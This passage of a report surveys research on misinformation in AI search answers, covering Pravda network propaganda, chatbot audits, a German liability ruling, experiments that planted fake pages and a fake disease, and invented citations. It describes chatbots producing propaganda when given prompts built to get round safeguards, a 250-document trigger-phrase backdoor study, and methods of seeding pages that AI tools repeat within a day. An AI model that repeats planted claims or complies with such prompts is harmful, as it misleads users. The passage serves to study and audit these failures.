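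Several major AI search products already seem to draw on machine-written pages for some of their answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources cited as machine-written.

### Unstable answers and false balance

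Most audits save one answer per question, but the next user may get a different one. Grossman and colleagues ran the same searches twice and compared the ranked lists of sources, using a measure on which 1 means identical. Google's AI overviews scored 0.69 and its ordinary results 0.86. When the wording of the search changed trivially, such as from "what is" to "what's", the overviews' score fell to 0.49. The wording of the answers tended to change along with the sources. Google may therefore get different questions right each time, even if its overall accuracy stays at 91%.

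A single bad source can also outweigh several good ones. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues found an overview that named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said Paul had won.

An overview can mislead on a disputed question without a clear factual error. About a third of the overviews on Grossman and colleagues' debate questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Readers who stop after the first sentence see only one answer to a question of values, such as the study's question of whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming.

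AI search answers can also make the opposite error and present a false claim as a respectable opinion. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam examined searches about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a scheme to control residents. In January 2026, 12.5% of the overviews about these cities treated the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Overviews about chemtrails, an older theory about aircraft trails, rarely mentioned the conspiracy. Kasianenko and colleagues take this as evidence that Google can build effective safeguards when it chooses to. The 15-minute-city answers resemble the "some say" articles in Liu's simulation, which kept a falsehood in circulation without endorsing it.

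### Would ordinary search do better?

As The Decoder points out, we can't tell from Oumi's error rate whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs. They tested three search engines, those engines' AI overviews, and three language models without web access. For the search engines, they assumed a "lazy" user who accepts the first result that gives a clear yes or no.

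When a system gave a definite answer, it was right 73.2% to 78.9% of the time, and no type of system clearly did best. But the search engines gave a definite answer to more than 83% of the questions, the AI overviews to about 80%, and the language model Qwen-Max to only 42.7%. If failing to give a definite answer counts as wrong, the search engines got 62% to 72% of the questions right, the overviews 56% to 61%, and the language models 34% to 55%.

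A program that always answered "yes" would match or beat most of these systems on the overall measure, because yes was the right answer to 69% of the questions. All nine systems did much worse when the right answer was no. The search engines got more than 88% of the yes questions right but only 32% to 45% of the no questions, even after the researchers excluded cases without a decision. This matters for misinformation because when someone asks whether a false rumour is true, the right answer is no.

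The answers treated as correct also came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which read one relevant passage per question and was one of the systems tested. Some of those answers may be wrong or out of date. Penalising indecision can also be unfair, since a vague health question may deserve an uncertain answer. The comparison is still useful evidence against assuming that ordinary search results are reliable whenever AI answers are not.

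### Audits of news answers

News is harder to score than trivia, because an answer can get every date right and still misrepresent a story. In early 2025 the BBC asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news. Its journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems and 19% of answers citing BBC material contained factual errors.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger audit in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated fact from opinion and avoided adding opinions of its own. They found a significant problem with at least one of these in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, while 20%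 had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

The journalists could recognise distortions that an automated checker would miss. But they knew they were rating AI answers, and their employers compete with these products for readers. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which gave attribution more weight than it would have in an ordinary question. The 45% is best read as the share of answers a news editor would send back, while the 20% is closer to an error rate.

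Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported worse results in May 2026. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. Here too, an answer counted as a failure if it failed on any one criterion. If the accuracy failures were mostly factual errors, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, and those judgments depend heavily on who sets the standard.

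The 36% is worrying on its own, but it isn't comparable with Oumi's 9% because Oumi judged accuracy on a single fact, while a long answer about an election can contain many mistakes.

### Liability for an invented connection

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements from its AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered complaints and frequent name changes. It had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies.

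German law protects search engines that only list other people's pages. They generally have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable if they had to check every page first. The court held that this protection doesn't cover Google's overviews, because Google's system had evaluated the pages and written new statements, which were therefore Google's own. The court added that people can use the internet well without overviews, and that Google could have compared its text with the pages behind it. Xu and colleagues automated essentially this check.

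Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users' ability to check a statement doesn't remove liability for it, and that an overview would be of little use if they had to verify every link. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar overview still appeared eight days later.

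The ruling is an interim injunction, and the court rejected a few of the publishers' requests. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view and cites related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. On 1 June, however, a Berlin court treated AI summaries as information from third-party websites, not as Google's own commercial communication, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may clarify the matter in an appeal from Hamm.

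The Munich court gave particular weight to the absence of the false statements from the linked pages. It is less clear how the court would treat an overview that accurately summarised a false page. Liability also requires somebody with a legal claim and a reason to sue. A publisher accused of fraud has both, but hardly anyone would sue over the wrong opening year for a museum, so most of the errors auditors count will never reach a court.

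## Audits of chatbots for planted propaganda

Most errors in AI search answers are accidental, but some auditors look for falsehoods that someone published deliberately. They ask chatbots about these falsehoods and count how often the chatbots repeat them. The usual test case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites named after the Russian word for "truth".

### The Pravda network

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites and covered 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as The Decoder reports. The sites look like news outlets but mostly collect material from pro-Kremlin sources and translate it in bulk.

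NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, counted 3.6 million articles from the Pravda network in 2024. NewsGuard researchers Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez put the 2025 total at 6.3 million, or about 17,000 a day, on nearly 300 sites in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (2026). They say these articles repeated 115 false claims. If every article repeated one of those claims, each claim would appear in about 55,000 articles on average, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of a claim that appeared on 11 of the network's sites. Most of the articles presumably contain ordinary pro-Kremlin news and none of the claims in NewsGuard's catalogue.

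Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers infer that they are meant for machines. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is evidence that at least some propagandists intend to influence AI, but it doesn't show that they succeed. People who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor paid per article would publish in bulk whether or not the articles were meant for machines.

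LLM grooming could work through a model's training text or through web search. Grooming through search is much easier to stop, because a company can block propaganda sites from its search tool without retraining the model.

### NewsGuard's audits

For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard takes false claims from its catalogue and asks each chatbot about every claim in three ways. The "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether something happened, the "leading" prompt assumes that it did, and the "malign" prompt asks for help spreading the claim and may include tricks to get around a model's safeguards. An answer counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if it neither refutes nor repeats it, and as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a warning to be careful.

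In its March 2025 audit of the Pravda network, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's claims and collected 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles, and 56 answers linked to them, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

Every question in the audit was about a claim that the network had already spread, and a third of the prompts asked for propaganda, so the 33% figure doesn't show how often people who ask about the news get Russian propaganda. A chatbot can write a convincing article about an invented event without having seen a Pravda page, because the prompt supplies the story. The German broadcaster DW obtained unpublished figures, apparently for this audit, which put wrong answers to neutral and leading prompts at about 16%. If the figures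 are for this audit, chatbots must have complied with the requests for propaganda about two thirds of the time. That is a real weakness, but it mostly concerns misuse by propagandists and provides little evidence about whether planted text reaches ordinary users.

NewsGuard also runs a general audit, which tests chatbots on ten recent false claims per round, whatever their source. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated 18% of false claims in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which allowed chatbots to answer questions about recent events but exposed them to unreliable pages.

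The chatbots also debunked more claims, 65% compared with 51% before, which the headline omits. The doubling looks less like a trend when the other rounds are included. Figures for the first round come from IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*, and those for the middle rounds come from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), its June 2025 report and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

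| Round | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of claims that chatbots repeated nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, but fell by a third between July 2024 and July 2025. Each round uses a new set of ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated under every prompt would add ten percentage points. The decline in non-responses is much clearer, and the debunking rate was higher in all three 2025 rounds than in any 2024 round. In January 2026, chatbots repeated more than 28% of the claims (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026), which is well within the earlier range.

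A difference between two rounds of the general audit therefore means little, and the rounds are comparable only as a series. The March 2025 figure doesn't belong in that series, because all 15 claims tested came from one network and some dated back to 2022. Comparisons between chatbots that answered the same questions in the same round are more reliable.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on pro-China falsehoods in August 2026. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that are sensitive in Beijing. A refusal leaves a user uninformed but doesn't plant a false belief, so the 53% doesn't measure how often these chatbots spread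 propaganda. The Western chatbots' 24% also doesn't show an improvement on the 35% of a year earlier, because the claims were different.

Results for a single chatbot are based on even fewer answers. In April 2026 Marchl and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about ten Russian falsehoods, using neutral and leading prompts. Claude repeated a falsehood in three of 20 answers (15%) and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts, and the researchers call the change a sharp increase. The 95% interval around 15% runs from about 3% to 38%, so the increase could be due to chance.

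One of those three answers does show how a chatbot can repeat a planted claim. A fake video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had deserted and stayed there illegally. *Le Point* had never reported this. Claude confirmed the report and cited a site in the Pravda network, apparently without looking for the story on the magazine's own website.

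### Flooding or missing coverage

NewsGuard attributes results like these to flooding, in which the Pravda network repeats a claim on so many pages that chatbots treat it as credible. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, blame data voids instead. They argue that a chatbot cites Pravda when hardly anyone else has written about the subject, whether or not anyone set out to influence the chatbot.

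If chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims because it publishes so much, they should do so even about well-covered events, and continue after reliable outlets respond. If the cause is instead data voids, meaning topics with little reliable coverage, Pravda pages should appear mainly in answers to obscure questions, and good coverage should displace them.

Alyukov and colleagues tested this on 22 April 2025 with 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major outlets had already debunked, and the other five closely matched details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 of them (5%) and referred to Pravda sites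 in 34 (8%).

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers that referred to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The data void account predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 416 answers suggests. The contrast depends on only three broad prompts, and repeating each one 32 times doesn't make up for having so few. The averages also hide large differences between products. Nearly all the references to the Pravda network came from Copilot, which gave only 104 of the answers, so close to a third of Copilot's answers must have referred to it.

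The chatbots that cited Pravda were not the ones that most often got things wrong. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The other false answers could have come from different websites, from the model's training, or from a tendency to go along with the question. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots invented their answers, because several repeated the same falsehoods. But when a prompt already contains the falsehood, several chatbots could agree to it independently.

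Most of the remaining 30 answers that mentioned Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or pointed out its link to disinformation. About a third presented it as one of several "conflicting reports", repeating the claim without endorsing it, as the "some say" articles did in Liu's simulation. Only one answer explicitly identified the Pravda site it listed as a source of disinformation.

NewsGuard found a repetition rate of 33%, while Alyukov and colleagues found 5%. Much of this gap probably comes from the malign prompts and NewsGuard's stricter rule on caveats. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including smaller ones such as Inflection's Pi. Timing could matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test several weeks after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the claims. The two audits differ much less on citations, with 12% of the answers in NewsGuard's test linking to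 Pravda articles.

Both sets of prompts can fairly be criticized. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set and chose obscure prompts. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users include people with an agenda, and that later tests get better results because chatbots have by then begun to cite debunks. It also gives prompts to researchers on request. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advertises similar testing to AI companies in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*. But Alyukov and colleagues wrote five of their 13 prompts to match Pravda stories, which made references to Pravda more likely for those prompts. Neither set is a sample of what people ask, so the resulting percentages don't estimate how often the public sees this material.

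Data voids and deliberate grooming can both contribute to a single false answer, though *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, treats them as separate causes. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will cover some subjects that nobody else has written about, even without targeting them, and a chatbot that searches for those subjects will find its articles. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, has reported that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

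Flooding therefore seems to work through search when reliable pages are missing, and there is little evidence that it can outweigh good coverage. If so, the number of articles matters less than how many subjects they cover and how quickly they appear. A fabricated report can be the only coverage of its subject for a few days. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fake report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites.

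Blocking the network's web addresses would only partly help. According to The Decoder, Copilot had stopped citing Pravda's websites by August 2025 and was instead citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

### From a web archive to a model

Neither of these audits can show whether a model learned the falsehoods in training. Most of the chatbots could search the web, and some of the claims were newer than the models' training text. The blogger ndurner raised this objection soon after NewsGuard's report. The models can't have learned those newer claims in training, so at least some of the repetition must have come from search or from the prompt.

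In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network in the web archive Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easier to copy, but many ordinary sites do this too.

Forty thousand pages would make up 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages. But as with medical misinformation in The Pile, their share of the pages on a given subject matters more than their share of the whole. Pravda pages may be a large part of the archive's pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia but a negligible part of those about the war.

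Before an archived page can affect a model, a developer has to use that part of the archive, and the page has to survive the removal of duplicates and low-quality text. The model then has to learn the claim and state it when somebody asks. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had learned particular articles by giving it the opening sentence of each and seeing whether it reproduced the rest. The test wasn't useful for the Pravda network, because the model's training text ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

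Its tests on older propaganda had mixed results:

- Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine at least 17 times in 2023. The model completed it almost word for word.
- The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them.
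- Many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run. In the pages that DFRLab checked, the archive had saved an empty shell without the article.

The Doppelgänger result shows most clearly why presence in an archive isn't enough, although a model could absorb a claim without memorising an article's wording. Conversely, the RT result is limited because a model that can recite an article from its first sentence may still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it. The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues showed that state media can shift a model's answers, but nobody has shown this for Pravda.

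DFRLab nonetheless writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites October 2025 research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase that had no other meaning in the training data. A false claim about Ukraine, by contrast, would appear alongside all the other training text about the country, which could weaken its effect.

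Developers can also remove the pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages blocked sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed nobody had published such a filter for Russian propaganda before. Larger companies say little about what they exclude, so outsiders can't tell how many of the archived pages reach their models.

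### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with what the same person would have found without the chatbot. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to make that comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false narratives spread since December 2025 by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative, and left out malign prompts. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access, and collected the AI summaries that three of the search engines displayed.

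One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise.

NPR checked whether each AI response opened with an accurate answer or challenged a misleading premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. Responses that met all three criteria counted as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

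To compare chatbots with search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often.

The rule for search results was lenient. A page with nine false articles and one accurate one would pass, even if the accurate one came last, where few people would open it. Pages with no relevant results also seem to have passed. The chatbots' advantage on these questions is therefore probably real, and NPR may have understated it. The higher failure rate of AI summaries is harder to interpret, because the summaries and the links below them were held to different standards.

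Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Bing's result is based on fewer than half of the 30 questions, because it showed no summary for the rest. Chatbots may do better than summaries because they can spend longer searching and comparing sources, but NPR didn't test this explanation.

Google said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar points and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. Microsoft said its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR shared the failed queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

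Google is right that few people type these questions, so the results don't give a rate for all searches. But data voids occur in rare questions, so a test that left them out would miss the problem. The point about useful context also has some merit. When asked about the Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in *Le Point* that doesn't exist, and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunk. The caveat helps a little, but a reader who stopped before it would have come away believing the report was real.

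State-controlled and state-aligned sites appeared about as often in the AI tools' citations as in the search results. Claude cited them more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Bad sources may have misled it, or both problems may have arisen on subjects where few other sources were available.

### The effect of fact-checks

If missing coverage is a large part of the problem, publishing a fact-check should improve later answers. The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examines this with 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Of 2,268 answers from four leading models, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left the matter unclear.

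The models rejected a story 93% of the time when at least one accredited fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76% of the time otherwise. They also sometimes used the particular vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended. This suggests that the models learned from the fact-checks, although the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

The fact-checks may not have caused the 17-point gap. Fact-checkers choose claims that have already attracted attention, and journalists write about those claims too. A model might have rejected a famous fabrication because of ordinary news reports, even if no fact-checker had checked it.

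Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gives firmer evidence that fact-checks help when a model has them at hand. Researchers built a collection of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave models the most relevant ones along with each claim, which made the models much better at judging the claims. Ordinary web search helped less consistently, partly because some models failed to find useful pages. The collection usually contained the right fact-check, whereas on the web a chatbot has to find it among copies of the falsehood.

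Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked public chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing their own articles about them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months (Full Fact, 2026). Some chatbots began giving correct answers within days and cited Full Fact's work, while others kept giving wrong answers. Staff chose claims they were already investigating, so the count isn't an error rate. The corrections that cited Full Fact are fairly direct evidence that its articles affected chatbots' answers through search, but the other cases show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

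Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that press coverage of the Pravda network might have pushed its sites up the search results. PageRank counts a link from a news article in a site's favour, even if the article calls the site a fraud. Journalists can avoid boosting the site by leaving out the link or by using a standard tag to ask search engines to ignore it.

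A fact-check also takes time to write, and a fabricated story spreads fastest in its first few days. Chatbots may shorten that delay for some readers by finding corrections in languages those readers don't speak. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that for some conspiracy theories the only debunking was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found it and explained it to him in English.

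## Cases of inventions traced from source to reuse

Audits count how often chatbots repeat a falsehood, but they seldom show where it started or which pages it passed through before reaching the chatbot. In a few cases, people have traced a single invention from page to page, sometimes starting from one they had made up themselves.

### A Google update that never happened

In September 2025 Lily Ray, who runs a search marketing consultancy, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news about her field (*The AI Slop Loop*, Ray, 2026). Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released. Core updates are broad changes to Google's ranking systems, and website owners follow them closely because a site can lose many of its visitors overnight. Ray knew at once that the answer was wrong, because Google hadn't named its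 core updates for years and already had a search feature called "Perspectives". Perplexity cited two pages, both posts on marketing agencies' blogs that Ray judged to be machine-written.

Ray documented Perplexity's answer and its two sources. She also published screenshots of AI answers that described the update's effects, and in April 2026 she wrote that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were still describing them. Her "working theory" is that a model invented the update in one article, automated sites rewrote the article, and AI search tools took the number of pages as confirmation.

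Ray doesn't date the pages or show which one copied which. Copying is still the most likely explanation, because separate inventions tend to differ and these pages give the same month and name. But their common source could have been a person's mistake, and two models might have picked "Perspectives" independently, since it was already a Google term. Ray also says that the false posts are now in training data, which is plausible but untested. She knew enough from her job to spot the error, but she also sells advice on AI search and so benefits from concern about it.

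Perplexity's chief executive saw her complaint on social media and alerted his head of search. That did not affect the blog posts, which other companies' products could still find.

### Two people who planted their own pages

In January 2026 Ray ran a test by posting a machine-written article on her own blog about another nonexistent core update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented both the update and the pizza as fact, and connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but its answer included a caveat that the story didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray's was the only site making the claim, so the answers must have come from there. The result also complicates her theory, because one page was enough without repetition.

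Ray's site is well known in her industry, which may have helped. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, therefore tried something similar on a personal site with little traffic. His page ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, put him first, and mentioned an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, while Claude did not accept it.

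Google told the BBC that hardly anyone would search for this, that such "data voids" can produce poor results, and that it was working to stop overviews from appearing in these cases. This defence is reasonable for the hot dog claim but weaker for core updates, which many people look up and which Google itself announces. Google's official list doesn't record updates that never happened. A search for an invented update finds the page where the claim began, and the system then has to treat the update's absence from the list as evidence against that page. ChatGPT's caveat suggests that a system can do this.

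Correction was patchy. Ray deleted her article after people told her that feeds and copying sites were spreading it, but she couldn't delete the copies. Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When he discussed his tests in *Scientific American*'s *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for the officers and got an overview that described them as real.

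Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then published a rival hot dog ranking with herself at the top, but the AI tool she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC article had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the article said the claim was false. In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to its AI answers, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The change gives Google grounds to act against such pages, but Google still has to find them.

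Germain deliberately chose a silly claim. He says companies are already influencing AI answers about health and personal finance in the same way, and that one answer about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania" to show how text gets into language models. Its supposed symptom was discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The team made the hoax obvious. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least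 one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that blue light caused it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. Osmanovic Thunström explained in *Scientific American*'s *This researcher made up a disease to test AI* that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after ruling those out. Few real patients would have got as far as that diagnosis.

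She had designed the experiment to follow text through Common Crawl and into training. But the first answers appeared within weeks of the first blog post, too soon for training, so they almost certainly came from web search. Some later ones may have come from training, but nobody has shown that they did.

The invention then entered a medical journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published that November, reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of its discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The *Retraction* notice (2026) says that the paper had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and that the staff had lost confidence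 in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

Nothing in the paper shows how its authors came across the disease. A chatbot may have suggested it, or they may have found a preprint through an ordinary search and not read past the title. The case therefore proves that a hoax reached both chatbots and a journal, but not that it reached the journal through a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, but she describes no test of this.

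*Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), which had been online for 23 months. Its listed authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, were invented. Several chatbots have since begun to describe the disease as a hoax. By then they could find reliable pages about it, including a Wikipedia article.

### Invented references in research papers

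References are easier to check than most claims, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In 2024, before anyone had counted invented references on a large scale, Jutta Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of ChatGPT. They found more than a hundred papers that appeared to contain undisclosed machine-written text, which Google Scholar listed among ordinary research. Their method could find only papers whose authors had left those phrases in.

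Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes always leave some titles unmatched, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 this excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the four collections they studied, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

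An audit in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University gives a much lower figure. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

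Both audits cover PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, so their rates can be compared. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, at about 51 references per paper, means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for 2025 imply one for about every 320 papers, a difference of more than 40 times. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for published papers. Many invented works have neither, so the team would have skipped them. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because anything besides invention that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. However, both teams found the sharpest rise from mid-2024.

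Specialists in language models also cite papers that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in 20 papers from leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers, or 2.59% of the total, in 2025.

Journals and preprint servers catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, which kept 85.3% of the invented references. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers Topaz's team had identified. Two former editors of leading medical journals want such papers retracted. Topaz prefers corrections when the invented reference is incidental, and notes that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

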